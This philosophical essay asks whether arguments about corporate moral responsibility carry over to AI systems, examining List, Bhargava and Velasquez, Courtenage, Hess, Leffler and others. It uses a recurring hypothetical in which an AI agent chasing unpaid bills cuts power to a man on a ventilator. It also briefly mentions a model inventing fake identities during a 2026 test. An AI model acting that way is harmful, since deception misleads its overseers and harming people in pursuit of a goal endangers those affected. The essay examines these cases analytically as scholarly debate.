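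One might reply that people who say they trust a bank are only relying on it, or are trusting the people who run it. According to a summary by Toronto Metropolitan University, Tallant and Pouryousefi argued in an earlier work, *Empirical and philosophical reflections on trust*, that people's anger at institutional groups, and their readiness to hold such groups morally responsible, imply that people trust the groups themselves as distinct from the individuals in them. That is a reasonable inference about what people believe. A customer whose bank has cheated her can be angry at it without knowing who works there.

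It is less clear that people's beliefs about companies can settle what companies are. Admiralty courts also had a settled practice of finding ships guilty, and that gives us no reason to think ships were moral agents. Tallant and Pouryousefi can reply that trust in companies is much more deeply embedded, in theory as well as everyday speech, and that a company can answer a complaint while a ship cannot. But their argument then depends largely on the company's ability to answer, and Pettit had already made the case for that. Velasquez could also accept every observation about how people treat companies and still hold that people only treat them "as if" they were agents.

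## The argument from corporations to AI systems

Suppose the realists are right, and some companies act in their own right and sometimes deserve blame. AI systems might still be a different matter, because a company could owe its fitness for blame to the people inside it. In 2021 List gave the fullest argument that the conclusion carries over. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes something an agent is how its internal states work together, whatever it is made of. Agency can therefore run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological (people and animals), electronic (robots and AI systems) and social (companies, courts and states).
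2. A company is in effect an artificial intelligence whose hardware consists of people, so group agents are a special case of AI.
3. Companies and AI systems can both cause harm for which no human being is fully responsible.
4. Wanting to close such a gap does not justify blaming the company or the AI system.
5. An entity is fit to be held responsible if it has moral agency, knowledge and control.
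6. Some companies meet these conditions.
7. Nothing about electronic hardware prevents an AI system from meeting them.
8. So an AI system could, in principle, be fit to be held responsible.

The claim about hardware rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a goal is its role in guiding behaviour. Similarly, a clock can keep time using springs, quartz crystals or dripping water. To support the claim that companies are a kind of AI, List borrows Rohit Parikh's phrase "social software", which covers procedures, such as voting systems, that carry out a computation through people's actions. For example, a board that votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion is running a short program, with its directors as the hardware. List also notes that companies and AI systems both combine information from many sources and have to keep their beliefs consistent and up to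 date.

He concludes that corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility. That is true if we use the words as he does, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts that software can deserve blame. Their doubt is about machines that don't include people, and a company still includes people even if we call it an AI system.

Responsibility gaps explain why List thinks the question is urgent, but they don't support his conclusion, as his hurricane example shows. At most, a gap suggests that we need to change something in our thinking, and List credits Hein Duijf with pointing out that we could change our standards for individuals instead. For AI, that might mean expecting more care from the firms that deploy it.

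The conclusion needs only the three conditions and the claim that electronic hardware is no barrier to meeting them. List uses companies as evidence for the claim about hardware, which is the weakest part of the argument. If moral agency is purely a matter of function, hardware is irrelevant by definition and we don't need companies to prove it. If it isn't, companies show only that we can build a moral agent out of other moral agents. Someone who thinks moral judgment requires a human mind somewhere in the system can accept everything List says about companies.

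List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, still calls group agents and AI systems "two different examples of a similar phenomenon". The similarity is that both can choose between alternatives and control what they do. List adds that this is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because the great apes can probably do the same and largely lack moral agency. So the similarity he defends there does not include moral agency, the capacity that matters most for blame.

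### The people who answer for an AI system

One objection is that people design, own and run AI systems, so people must bear all the responsibility for what the systems do. Critics of corporate responsibility make the same argument about a company's members. List answers that in both cases people are responsible only to the extent that they played one of three roles.

| Role | In a company | With an AI system |
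|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager, official or representative who acts knowingly and willingly | An operator who does so |
| Authorising | A director, owner, shareholder or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
| Designing | A founder, policy maker or institutional designer | A manufacturer, software designer or policy maker |

In the case of the AI agent that cut off power to the man on the ventilator, a manager who saw the order and let it through would have an enacting role. The executives who approved the system for overdue accounts, and any regulator who allowed it, had an authorising role. The engineers who built it without a check for medical equipment had a design role. All of them had an obligation to take some care before the system went live, and some may have obligations afterwards too. But each is responsible only for what they did in their role, and List sees no guarantee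 that these shares will add up to the responsibility we would have assigned to a human who cut off the power.

List compares designers to parents, who do a great deal to make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. This comparison helps him only if we have already established that the AI system is a moral agent, because we excuse the parents of an adult on the grounds that the adult is responsible instead. Parents of a four-year-old are much more responsible for what their child does, since the child acts on purpose but can't yet judge right and wrong well enough to take the blame. An AI system that is an intentional agent but not a moral one resembles the four-year-old.

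The philosopher Sven Nyholm would also assign more of the responsibility to humans, because he sees such machines as partners in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. List replies that a system that waits for a prompt may still make choices once it is running, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. He imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. The longer a system works without supervision, the less people carry out its decisions, and the more human responsibility lies with those who authorised it.

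We may also be able to close the gap without holding any AI system responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes AI systems as the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of an organisation, which extend what its people can do without taking over any of their responsibility. List's own theory of companies suggests a similar solution. He argued that if an intelligent system took over the work of someone's cerebellum, the resulting actions would still belong to the whole person. By the same reasoning, if an electricity company hands its overdue accounts to an AI agent, the disconnections are still the company's actions. If the company is fit to be held responsible, we can blame it for the death even though none of its employees is seriously at fault. We would then need to blame the AI system itself only if it wasn't acting for an organisation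 that could be held responsible, or if it did something quite outside the organisation's purposes.

### Constituting and causing

People constitute a company, but they only cause an AI system to exist. If everyone at a company left, nobody would remain to act for it, whereas an AI system could keep operating without the people who built it.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, illustrate the difference with a mortgage-approval program written by a racist programmer. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the program keeps treating applicants as it did before. They think a racist group whose members all reformed would change too, because the members would start to remove its racist policies. The contrast is real but less sharp than they suggest. A bank might keep marking down applicants from certain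 postcodes long after its racist employees have retired, because nobody remembers what the rule was for. But as long as the bank relies on employees to apply the rule, any of them could notice what it does and object.

One of List's referees raised a related worry. The List–Pettit theorem helps to show that a company's agency is more than its members' agency, but there is no similar theorem for AI systems and their makers. List replies that none is needed. Because a company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, it is tempting to conclude that they are nothing more than those attitudes, and the theorem helps to block this inference. The temptation doesn't arise with an AI system, because its designers only causally influenced its attitudes, which don't supervene on theirs. Similarly, a teacher may influence a pupil's opinions for life without those opinions being the teacher's.

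List is right about agency, and an AI system's independence from any human being is, if anything, easier to establish than a company's. But for groups there is also a formal reason to expect problems in assigning blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about procedures like those in the discursive dilemma. Any such procedure that never leaves a gap in responsibility and never produces "fragmentation" (roughly, different people answering for different parts of the outcome) must be a dictatorship. Groups that share decisions must therefore accept some gaps or some fragmentation. List offers no comparable reason to expect gaps from AI systems. Whether a particular system leaves one depends on what its designers and operators knew and how careful they were, which we have to find out case by case.

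### Answering for oneself without members

AI systems' lack of members matters most for moral judgment. A company can respond to a complaint with reasons, which is part of what Pettit means by conversability. In another footnote, List considers the suggestion that a company can do this only because its members can. If so, an AI system has no members to give it the ability. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so, and that an AI system could use a different mechanism.

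This leaves open what the mechanism would be. Suppose the man's daughter had phoned the electricity company to say that her father depended on a ventilator. Under the company's procedures, her message might have gone from a clerk to a supervisor to a policy committee, but a person at each stage would have had to understand why a ventilator matters, whereas an AI system would have to understand that itself.

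List describes two ways of building such an ability. Engineers could write moral rules into the system, or train it on many situations paired with the right decision, as they train systems to read chest X-rays. Rules are easier to check in advance, but morality is extremely hard to write down as a set of rules. For example, a rule against disconnecting anyone on a medical register would not protect a man who never registered. Training might lead the system to protect him, but it is harder to verify what a trained system has learned.

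List's example is a self-driving car that can avoid a child only by swerving and damaging the mirror of a parked vehicle. No set of instructions could cover every such situation, so the car has to assess situations itself, and List thinks this requires a form of moral agency. But this doesn't follow, because a car could reliably make the choices a decent driver would make without treating anything as a reason for them. Laukyte admitted the same difficulty about robots that copy good behaviour. Stronger evidence of moral agency would be a system that changed its decision when someone pointed out a consideration missing from its training, and then applied that consideration in later cases. Electronic hardware doesn't obviously rule this out, so List may still be right that AI systems could be moral agents. But the example of companies gives us no reason to expect it, because companies rely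 on people to recognise and apply new considerations.

Pettit's conversable agents also commit themselves by what they say. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for somebody else can't account for the commitments its words create, and that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. We then have to either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

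A company can make commitments more easily than an AI system because it usually lasts for years, owns assets, and will lose its lenders if it breaks its word. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large corporations, to be open to persuasion or dissuasion. It concludes that we can never rationally treat them as moral or legal agents. "Never" seems too strong, since a developer could keep one system running for decades and set aside money for it. But a developer can also replace a system before its promises fall due, leaving only the developer to keep them.

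### Reasons for and against blaming companies

Bhargava and Velasquez think the corporate model is a mistake from the start. They leave open whether AI systems can be responsible, and conclude only that looking at companies can't help us find out. Their argument has a moral part, about the reasons for and against blaming and punishing companies, and a metaphysical part, about whether a company can be responsible for a particular act.

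In the moral part, Bhargava and Velasquez go through seven reasons from the literature on companies. They assume that if none of these is both sound and applicable to AI systems, we can probably learn little about AI from corporate responsibility.

| Reason | Their answer |
|---|---|
| For: blaming the company makes up a shortfall in individual responsibility | A bad outcome doesn't create an amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear |
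| For: otherwise people could incorporate to escape blame | They would be to blame for setting up a company with that aim |
| For: blaming the company pushes its members to reform it | This punishes innocent members, and an AI system has no members |
| Against: innocent staff, customers and shareholders suffer | An AI system is not a group of people |
| Against: individual wrongdoers escape justice | An AI system doesn't act through individuals |
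| Against: future wrongdoers in the company go undeterred | No human being carries out the AI system's acts |
| Against: people may put the company's interests above its members' | The parts of an AI system, such as its chips, are not agents |

Most of this doesn't affect List's argument, because he doesn't argue from the benefits of blame. He agrees that a bad outcome doesn't entail that anyone is responsible, though he still writes as if each harm called for a certain amount of responsibility, which Bhargava and Velasquez rightly find puzzling. Their answer about people who incorporate to escape blame is a good one, but it counts against their own conclusion. It applies equally well to a manager who hands a decision to an AI agent in order to say later that "the algorithm did it", in List's phrase, so the debate about companies has taught us something about AI.

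They are least convincing on individual wrongdoers. They argue that an AI system acts by itself, so blaming it can't let anyone else off for the same act. Someone may be to blame for building it badly, but they treat that as a separate question, and it is the one people worry about in practice. When a European Parliament report suggested a legal status for robots in 2017, Noel Sharkey complained that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List replies that directors and managers can still be individually responsible even though their company is a legal person. Experience with companies is clearly relevant to this worry, whether or not List's reply reassures anyone.

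Bhargava and Velasquez's argument about punishment is stronger. They ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for killing someone, and whether we should infect it with a virus. They think this would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky to punish it for a tornado. When a court fines a company, by contrast, its shareholders lose money and its members have a reason to change how it works. List could suggest taking away the car's licence or any assets held in its name. Suspending the licence would protect the public, but a fine would only cost whoever had supplied the money. Corporate punishment works through the people who make up a company, so it gives us little idea of how to punish a machine, though this doesn't show that a car could never deserve blame.

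### Whether a company's acts are its own

For the metaphysical part of their argument, Bhargava and Velasquez grant that companies have beliefs, intentions and all the capacities that responsibility requires. They then ask whether any of the people who carried out a company's bad act are responsible for it.

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that even if some companies are capable of moral responsibility, they have an excuse, because they got their intentions from their members and could not refuse them. They compare such a company to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he has to commit a crime. But the neuroscientist is an outsider who interferes with a mind that already exists. If a company has a mind, that mind consists of its members and their procedures, and we don't excuse a murderer on the grounds that his neurons caused him to kill. The comparison fits AI systems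 better, since engineers do shape them from outside. The argument also contradicts the concession that some companies are capable of responsibility, because that capability requires control. Like Rönnegard's objection about autonomy, it is strongest when one powerful director gets his way.

They argue that even if none of the people is responsible, we still can't attribute the act to the company. If someone sprays graffiti on a painting in a museum, being in the building and capable of vandalism doesn't make you the vandal. Having the right intention isn't enough either. In their example, a mafia boss plans to murder a rival at a wedding, but before he can act, the toddler in his arms shoots the rival dead with what the toddler thinks is a toy gun. The toddler is not responsible, and the boss wanted the man dead, but the boss did not murder him. They conclude that theories of corporate responsibility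 show at most that a company has bad attitudes, because the theories don't explain how those attitudes cause an employee's actions.

This is a fair demand, and List's idea that an agent's intention has to make the difference to what happens can meet it. His test is that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The mafia boss fails this test because the toddler would have fired whatever the boss intended. The electricity company passes because the disconnection depended on its policy, not on which dispatcher was chosen.

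Bhargava and Velasquez reject the simpler answer that a company gives its employees orders, because they think the members would then be ordering themselves. That may be true of a small partnership, but in a large company the people who make a policy are usually not the people who carry it out.

They also complain that corporate theories cannot account for excuses. If a foreign official had planted a mole in BP who caused its oil spill, BP would not be to blame, and they think its accusers couldn't explain why. List's test explains it, because the mole would have acted whatever BP's policies were. They then set the harder challenge of describing a group that has an excuse for a bad act and whose attitudes are not simply those of its members. They say no example comes easily to mind.

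In List's example, a court of three judges finds a man liable for breach of contract although none of them personally thinks he is. Suppose that the two judges who believed the contract prohibited his act did so only because the plaintiff had forged a page of it. The verdict would then be wrong and would match no judge's own opinion, but the court would have an excuse because it lacked the relevant knowledge through no fault of its own.

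So List's theory can withstand the metaphysical argument. Had the argument succeeded, we could no longer cite companies as proof that something other than a human being can deserve blame, but it would not have shown that AI systems can't. Bhargava and Velasquez agree, saying that these objections don't apply to AI systems because they don't act through other agents, and that it may be easier to argue for AI responsibility directly. Arguing directly makes sense whatever we think of companies, because an argument for AI responsibility has to explain where a machine's moral judgment comes from, and a comparison with companies can't explain that.

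### Licensing AI systems for high-stakes uses

List proposes that powerful organisations should have to qualify as responsible agents before they may operate in high-stakes settings. Society would decide which settings count, and could also require the organisations to hold assets or insurance. List says that if the company behind the 1987 ferry disaster fell short of the conditions for responsible agency, nobody should have allowed it to run a ferry service.

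List proposes a looser rule for AI systems. Regulators would allow an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting if it was fit to be held responsible, or if legal representatives took full responsibility for it. Where it is unrealistic to build a responsible system, he suggests strict liability for owners or operators. He expects this would encourage safer designs and lead owners and operators to buy insurance. One of his referees suggested a variant based on an employer's liability for its employees. If an AI system acted unreasonably by an objective standard while serving its deployer's purposes, the law could hold the deployer liable, whether or not the system understood moral reasons. List also describes Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposed "ethical black box", which would continuously record a system's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its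 decisions after an accident.

Testing whether a system is fit to be held responsible is an odd way to prevent harm. Many people who can tell right from wrong commit crimes, and a system that passed the test might also behave badly, while one with no grasp of morality might have an excellent safety record.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (Da Silva 2022) makes a similar point about medicine. Human doctors misdiagnose and injure many patients. If a diagnostic system does better, banning it because it isn't a moral agent could lead to more deaths, and regulators can check such tools and take dangerous ones off the market. Da Silva also doubts that engineers could build moral AI, partly because AI that could reason was still "largely conceptual". That reason is now outdated, but the medical example doesn't depend on it.

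List's rule would allow the diagnostic system as long as somebody accepted liability for it, so the case for the rule depends largely on whether that liability is fair. Da Silva thinks it isn't, because a responsibility gap exists only when the designers and operators are not fully responsible, and strict liability treats them as if they were. This objection confuses having to pay with being blamed. A hospital chain that chooses to use a system and profits from it can fairly be made to pay for the system's mistakes without being accused of wrongdoing. The objection is stronger when a tool keeps changing after its sale, since the developer has lost contact with it and the hospital can't catch every change. The employer model would be less strict in such cases, because the hospital would pay only if the system had acted unreasonably.

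Da Silva adds that existing strict liability covers much smaller harms than, say, a mistaken military strike. Nuclear power is an exception. International conventions make a plant's operator strictly liable for accidents, though they also let states cap what the operator has to pay.

Another of Da Silva's objections is based on the difference between constituting and causing. Some members of a company have agreed to answer for it, and the company's rules identify them. Nobody stands in that relation to an AI system, so there is no obvious person to make liable. A licence could solve this, because whoever applied for it would have to accept liability. Da Silva replies that the most plausible version of this solution holds those who answer for a company responsible for what the company's AI does. That is probably correct, and it means that List's fallback is more an application of the rules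 for companies than a new rule for AI, but this is not a reason to reject it.

As an alternative, Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. If this works even in medicine, List's condition shouldn't apply to every high-stakes use. But if all developers paid the same premium, a careless one would have little financial reason to improve. The insurer could charge more to developers whose systems caused more harm, but for them the scheme would then be much like strict liability.

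## Whether being programmed or lacking consciousness rules out responsibility

Some philosophers think an AI system could not deserve blame even if it recognised moral considerations and acted on them, because others chose its goals or because it feels nothing. Both objections seem to apply to companies too. Founders decide what a company is for, and hardly anyone believes a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. So anyone who uses these objections against machines must either reject corporate responsibility as well or explain what companies have that machines lack.

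### Manipulation arguments

Arguments about installed goals often start from a story about manipulation. In one by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann and Beth teach philosophy in the same department. Ann works all day because she has thought hard about her values and cares most about philosophy. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, and the dean wants her to publish more. He hires brainwashers who secretly give her the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as content with her life. Mele thinks Ann governs her own life and Beth, at least at first, does not. Their minds now work the same way, so the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

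On Mele's account, roughly, people do not act autonomously on a value if somebody instilled it by bypassing their control over their own minds and they can't get rid of it. Such manipulation also affects whom we blame. If the brainwashers had instead given Beth an overpowering hatred of a colleague and she had wrecked his office, most of us would blame the dean.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply Mele's account to robots. They argue that even if a robot had all the capacities that moral agency usually requires, having been engineered would undermine its autonomy and therefore its responsibility. They adapt this argument from work on groups. People set a group's goals much as engineers set a robot's, so doubts about whether a group's goals are really its own also apply to robots. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they repeat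 the argument and also consider whether people and robots could together form a responsible collective agent, such as an electricity company that relies on an AI agent. But if a group of people isn't autonomous, adding a robot is unlikely to make it autonomous.

Beth already had values and could reflect on them before the brainwashers bypassed that ability, whereas a robot that starts out with its goals has no earlier self to bypass. The robot is more like Ernie, a man in another of Mele's stories. A goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg, knowing from the laws of nature that it will grow into Ernie and that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and thinks about his values as much as anyone does. Some people believe that he isn't responsible for the act because Diana planned it. Others see no difference between Ernie and a man with the same life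 whom nobody planned. Ernie's case is much less clear than Beth's, so the argument against robots being responsible is weaker than the comparison with brainwashing suggests.

Engineers also lack Diana's foresight. Anthropic, for example, presumably did not plan for its Mythos 5 model to invent fake identities during a test in 2026. But we can excuse someone for acting on a goal even if nobody planned for them to have it. If a brain tumour had given Beth her hatred, we would still hesitate to blame her. Both the tumour and the brainwashers leave her unable to assess her new hatred and reject it. If that is why we excuse her, then a robot's responsibility depends much more on whether it can assess and revise the goals it started with than on who supplied them.

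### Courtenage's exemption for companies

*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) uses a manipulation argument to excuse machines, but not companies, from moral responsibility. The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Kane's idea of "covert nonconstraining control", in which people do what they want, but somebody else has secretly arranged for them to want it.

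Suppose X secretly ensures that Y can do nothing except harm Z, for example by ruining Z's reputation or emptying Z's bank account. Courtenage thinks Y can still be responsible for the choice if it is what Y really wanted to do. But if X interferes with Y's mind so that Y cannot even conceive of leaving Z alone, Y is not to blame. Courtenage compares designing a machine to this second kind of interference, because a design determines what the machine will want as well as what it can do. A design that did not determine what the machine will want would be useless, since nobody could be sure the machine would serve its purpose.

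Companies and universities are designed too. A university's charter might prevent it from mining gold, for example. But its members have free will that the charter did not give them, and they can rewrite its policies based on their own values. Courtenage concludes that a collective's design manipulates it only partially, and that only total manipulation is an excuse. A machine's users and developers can also change it, but they are not part of it, so their free will does not become part of its will.

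The two sides disagree about which view is standard. Courtenage describes a general consensus that suitably organised collectives can be responsible, while Hakli and Mäkelä say the standard view is that collectives, robots and animals cannot be.

Manipulation probably doesn't have to be total to excuse someone. If the brainwashers who made Beth hate her colleague had left the rest of her mind alone, we would still excuse her for wrecking his office. A better test would be whether she could have used the rest of her mind to notice the hatred and resist it. Companies often pass that test, because their members can notice that a policy is wrong and change it. But then a company's freedom comes from its members, which is a problem for anyone who uses companies to prove that something other than a human being can control its own choices.

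Courtenage also argues that a machine can't escape its design by using random numbers or by rewriting its own code. A person who lets a die decide has chosen to obey it, whereas a machine uses random numbers because of its design. A machine that rewrites its code would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. The point about randomness is convincing, but the point about rewriting would excuse almost everybody from responsibility. People also judge their values by other values, which they got from parents, teachers and friends, and we don't usually conclude that their parents still control them.

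Courtenage eventually allows that a machine might be free enough to be responsible if its design influences it weakly enough. The example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from the happy people it meets. Courtenage doesn't say how weak the influence has to be, so this is a large concession. The argument best fits programs with one fixed task, such as recognising faces. Today's AI agents learn from text by millions of people with conflicting aims, and their developers only partly succeed in shaping the result. It is at least unclear that this process influences an agent more strongly than a strict upbringing influences a person.

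### List's conditions for free will

List defends a more favourable view of machines in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He proposes that an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
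- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

An adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances meets these conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List thinks that companies meet them too, for the same explanatory reasons that he calls them agents, and that some AI systems may as well. In the case of the man who died when an electricity company cut off power to his ventilator, the conditions apply roughly as follows.

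| Condition | If the company's offices disconnected him | If an AI agent disconnected him |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | The company wanted customers to pay and acted on its billing records | The AI agent was pursuing lower unpaid bills and had found that disconnection worked |
| Alternative possibilities | The company could have kept its medical check | The AI agent could have continued with payment plans |
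| Causal control | A different policy would have kept the crew away | A different goal, or different beliefs about what worked, would have stopped the order |

The entries for the AI agent assume that it really has beliefs and goals. One reason to doubt this is that a language model may give different people inconsistent answers. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that such a model might still have beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world would help it predict text. They consider the question largely empirical. Gurnee and Tegmark provide some evidence for such beliefs, having found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

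A more familiar worry is that a computer can only do what its program and present state dictate. Almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey said that free will is compatible with determinism, but some hold this view because they don't think free will requires alternative possibilities. Dennett sometimes took this position, citing Martin Luther's supposed words "Here I stand; I can do no other." List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning values he was not prepared to give up. An AI system that refused to disconnect a sick man because of values it acquired in training might be in the same position.

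List explains how a deterministic system can have alternatives by distinguishing levels of description. Suppose we describe the AI agent as aiming to reduce unpaid bills and as having registered that a customer is sixty days overdue. That description fits a vast number of exact states of the computer, some of which lead to a payment plan and some to a disconnection. Each exact state allows only one outcome, but the description of the agent allows both. List thinks this broader sense of possibility matters for choice because agents, not circuits, make choices. The objection that the description leaves the outcome open only because it omits details threatens human free will just as much, since we also describe a person's beliefs and wishes without mentioning their neurons.

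List denies that a chess computer has free will, although it might seem to meet these conditions by considering its legal moves and picking the one that scores best. He would attribute free will only where treating something as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative, and a rule that takes each position to the next explains the computer's moves at least as well. Companies may well pass that test. The philosopher Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, rejects the idea that companies are "effectively puppets" of outside forces, arguing that they act from their own motives and respond to reasons.

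List's account answers an extreme version of the objection about installed goals. If free will required control over everything that shaped one's character, no human being would have it, and judges don't require this of defendants. But Mele doesn't require it either. After the brainwashing, Beth meets all three of List's conditions. She has beliefs and goals, could take a day off if she chose to, and works because she intends to. List can say that she has free will but isn't responsible, because he considers free will necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. But the extra requirement he names is moral agency, which Beth also has. He seems to need a further condition about how agents acquire their goals, or what they can do with them afterwards.

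Courtenage thinks functional theories like List's cannot include such a condition, because they rely on what we can observe and covert manipulation is hidden. This is a poor objection, because List treats behaviour only as evidence of agency, and investigators can examine an agent's history as well as its behaviour. The history may even be easier to examine for an AI system than for a person, because the developer can keep a record of its training.

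The most plausible condition to add is that agents must be able to examine the goals others gave them and abandon those goals for good reasons. The electricity company could do this. An AI agent might too, if it would stop pursuing its goal by disconnecting people once it learned what this does to those on ventilators. But a system that could do this would already be responding to moral reasons. If this is the right condition, being programmed is not a separate obstacle to responsibility, and the difficulty is again whether a machine can make moral judgments.

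### Feeling, understanding and guilt

List leaves consciousness out of his account of free will. He thinks something could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and vice versa. But responsibility might require experience. As Courtenage recounts, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are "moral zombies" because responsibility requires moral understanding, which is impossible without sentience.

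An agent need not have felt a particular harm to understand why it matters. People born unable to feel physical pain, for example, still know that they shouldn't burn anyone. But these people do feel grief and fear, so their example doesn't show that an agent could understand harm without ever having felt anything.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a responsible agent needs moral self-awareness, which involves a felt attitude to the thought "I will do wrong". She believes that a suitably organised company can have this self-awareness because its human members can feel that attitude, but that a machine cannot. If she is right, the responsibility of companies is no precedent for the responsibility of AI systems, even though a company has no feelings beyond those of its members.

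Hess argues that moral agency does not require felt experience. On her account, a company's structure contains a coherent set of commitments about what is true and what matters, and these reliably guide what it does. A company can therefore be a moral agent in Immanuel Kant's sense without being conscious. A Kantian moral agent acts on principles and rejects any that it could not will everyone to follow. The electricity company, for example, could have examined its policy of disconnecting overdue customers regardless of what happened to them, found that it could not want every supplier of necessities to behave like that, and changed the policy. This requires reasoning and a way of making staff comply with the result, but no step seems to require feeling. A sceptic will reply that the people who did the reasoning would all have feelings. An AI system that reasoned in this way would therefore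 test Hess's claim better than a company does.

Others insist on consciousness because they think blame requires a capacity for guilt. Courtenage attributes such an argument to Baddorf, who connects holding someone accountable with resentment. When you resent someone who has wronged you, you want them to realise what they did to you. If they do, they will normally feel guilty, and guilt is painful. A company cannot have that experience, so it seems the wrong sort of thing to resent.

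Hess and Gunnar Björnsson reply that a company can have states that serve the same function as guilt. Guilt leads people to admit what they did, try to repair the damage and behave differently in future. After the man's death, the electricity company could investigate, apologise to his daughter, compensate her and restore the medical check. It could do this because it had judged its conduct wrong, not just to protect its reputation. Some of the staff might feel terrible, but the company's response would not have to depend on their feelings.

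Whether this is enough depends on what we think blame calls for. If blame means that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, something that cannot suffer cannot fully deserve blame, however well it imitates guilt. If blame is instead a demand that the wrongdoer recognise the wrong and put it right, a company can meet that demand. This second view seems closer to what people want from companies. The man's daughter could reasonably reject an apology from a company that changed nothing, but it would be odd for her to complain that the company itself felt no pain.

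An AI system could write the dead person's daughter a moving apology in seconds, but the apology would show very little about whether the system has a functional equivalent of guilt. To have one, the system would have to apply its judgment about the death to its later decisions, which it cannot do by itself if it keeps no memory of past tasks. If the developer retrains the system after the daughter complains, the developer has responded to her by repairing the system, but the system itself has not responded.

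Courtenage rejects the consciousness requirement for the simpler reason that we blame and boycott companies even though we know they aren't conscious. This shows that people blame companies, but not that companies deserve it. Someone who thinks guilt is essential to blame will say that blaming companies is a mistake or a useful fiction.

### Companies as zombies

Olof Leffler thinks corporate agency is partly a useful fiction. *Zombies Incorporated* compares companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. Leffler holds that a state is mental only if its owner could in principle experience it. If so, companies only mimic beliefs and desires, and the same would be true of unconscious AI systems. Neither would be a real agent, let alone a responsible one in the ordinary sense.

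Leffler's main argument that companies are not "standard agents", meaning agents with the same type of psychology as a human being, is moral. We owe any standard agent an important kind of concern that we do not owe companies. To support this, Leffler imagines a president settling a dispute between a union that wants a 5% pay rise and employers who want to invest the money instead. Either decision would satisfy the same amount of desire and have the same effects on jobs and growth. Leffler thinks the president should obviously favour the workers, and hence that a company's desires count for less than a person's.

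Another example is about punishment. Killing a man because he drives a very polluting car and denies climate change would be monstrous, but it seems acceptable to shut down a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation, even if it has done exactly as much damage as the man. Leffler is more confident of judgments like these than of any philosophical theory that treats companies as equal to people.

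Leffler's argument works well against anyone who thinks that companies are our moral equals. It is much weaker against List or Hess, because neither needs to say that a company has a human psychology. To show that companies have no mental states at all, Leffler has to rely on the claim that mental states must be accessible to experience, which functionalists reject.

Leffler says the arguments leave companies' status as moral agents "mostly untouched", because even a zombie could have working equivalents of the abilities that blame requires. Leffler suspects that real companies often lack those abilities but recommends blaming them anyway, as a kind of bluff. Parents do the same when they scold a small child for eating a sweet the child could not resist. If the public blames a company loudly enough, the people in it have a reason to create an office that reviews its mistakes, which brings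 the company closer to being a moral agent.

The bluff works because a company contains people who dislike the criticism and can change how the company is run. An AI system contains no such people. Blaming it might embarrass its developer into improving it, but complaining to the developer would do this more directly and without pretence.

### Whether responsible agents have moral claims of their own

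One traditional argument against corporate responsibility is that if companies were moral agents, they would be persons and so have rights like ours, which would be absurd. Hess answers that something can be a moral agent without being a person. The same worry could arise about AI systems, because people might refuse to hold a machine responsible for fear of having to respect it as well.

Jon Garthoff's view that companies have obligations but no moral standing, because they feel nothing, would remove that fear. On his view, labour unions are like companies in this respect, while conscious animals that cannot understand reasons are like infants, with moral standing but no obligations. In *Decomposing Legal Personhood* he argues that legal systems should stop assuming that whatever has obligations must also have rights, and vice versa. He applies this argument to *Citizens United*, the 2010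 decision in which the US Supreme Court extended free-speech protections to corporations. Scholars Strategy Network's *Corporations, Animals, and Legal Personhood* presents his distinction as a reason to revisit the decision.

Garthoff's view implies separate tests for whether an AI system has obligations and whether anyone has obligations to it. A system that could follow moral reasons but felt nothing would have obligations, but nobody would owe it anything. A system that felt pain but could not reason about its conduct would, like an animal, be owed obligations but have none. This division is clear and sensible, but it has a strange consequence for blame. A court that convicts an innocent company wrongs the members who lose money or reputation, whereas a court that convicted an innocent AI system with no feelings and no members would make a mistake without wronging the system. Garthoff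 can accept this, but it suggests that fairness to the accused, which is a large part of how we blame people, would have no role in blaming such machines.

Kenneth Silver, by contrast, thinks that people who accept corporate agency should also accept that companies are moral patients. According to Leffler, the proposed grounds for moral status that Silver considers include having ends of one's own, being able to reason, being able to care about things, and feeling pleasure or pain. People who call companies agents already grant them ends and some form of reasoning, and a few also grant them emotions. Silver admits that companies don't seem conscious, but he thinks we are badly placed to judge because they are so unlike us. Since we might be wronging them, he wants us to keep an open mind.

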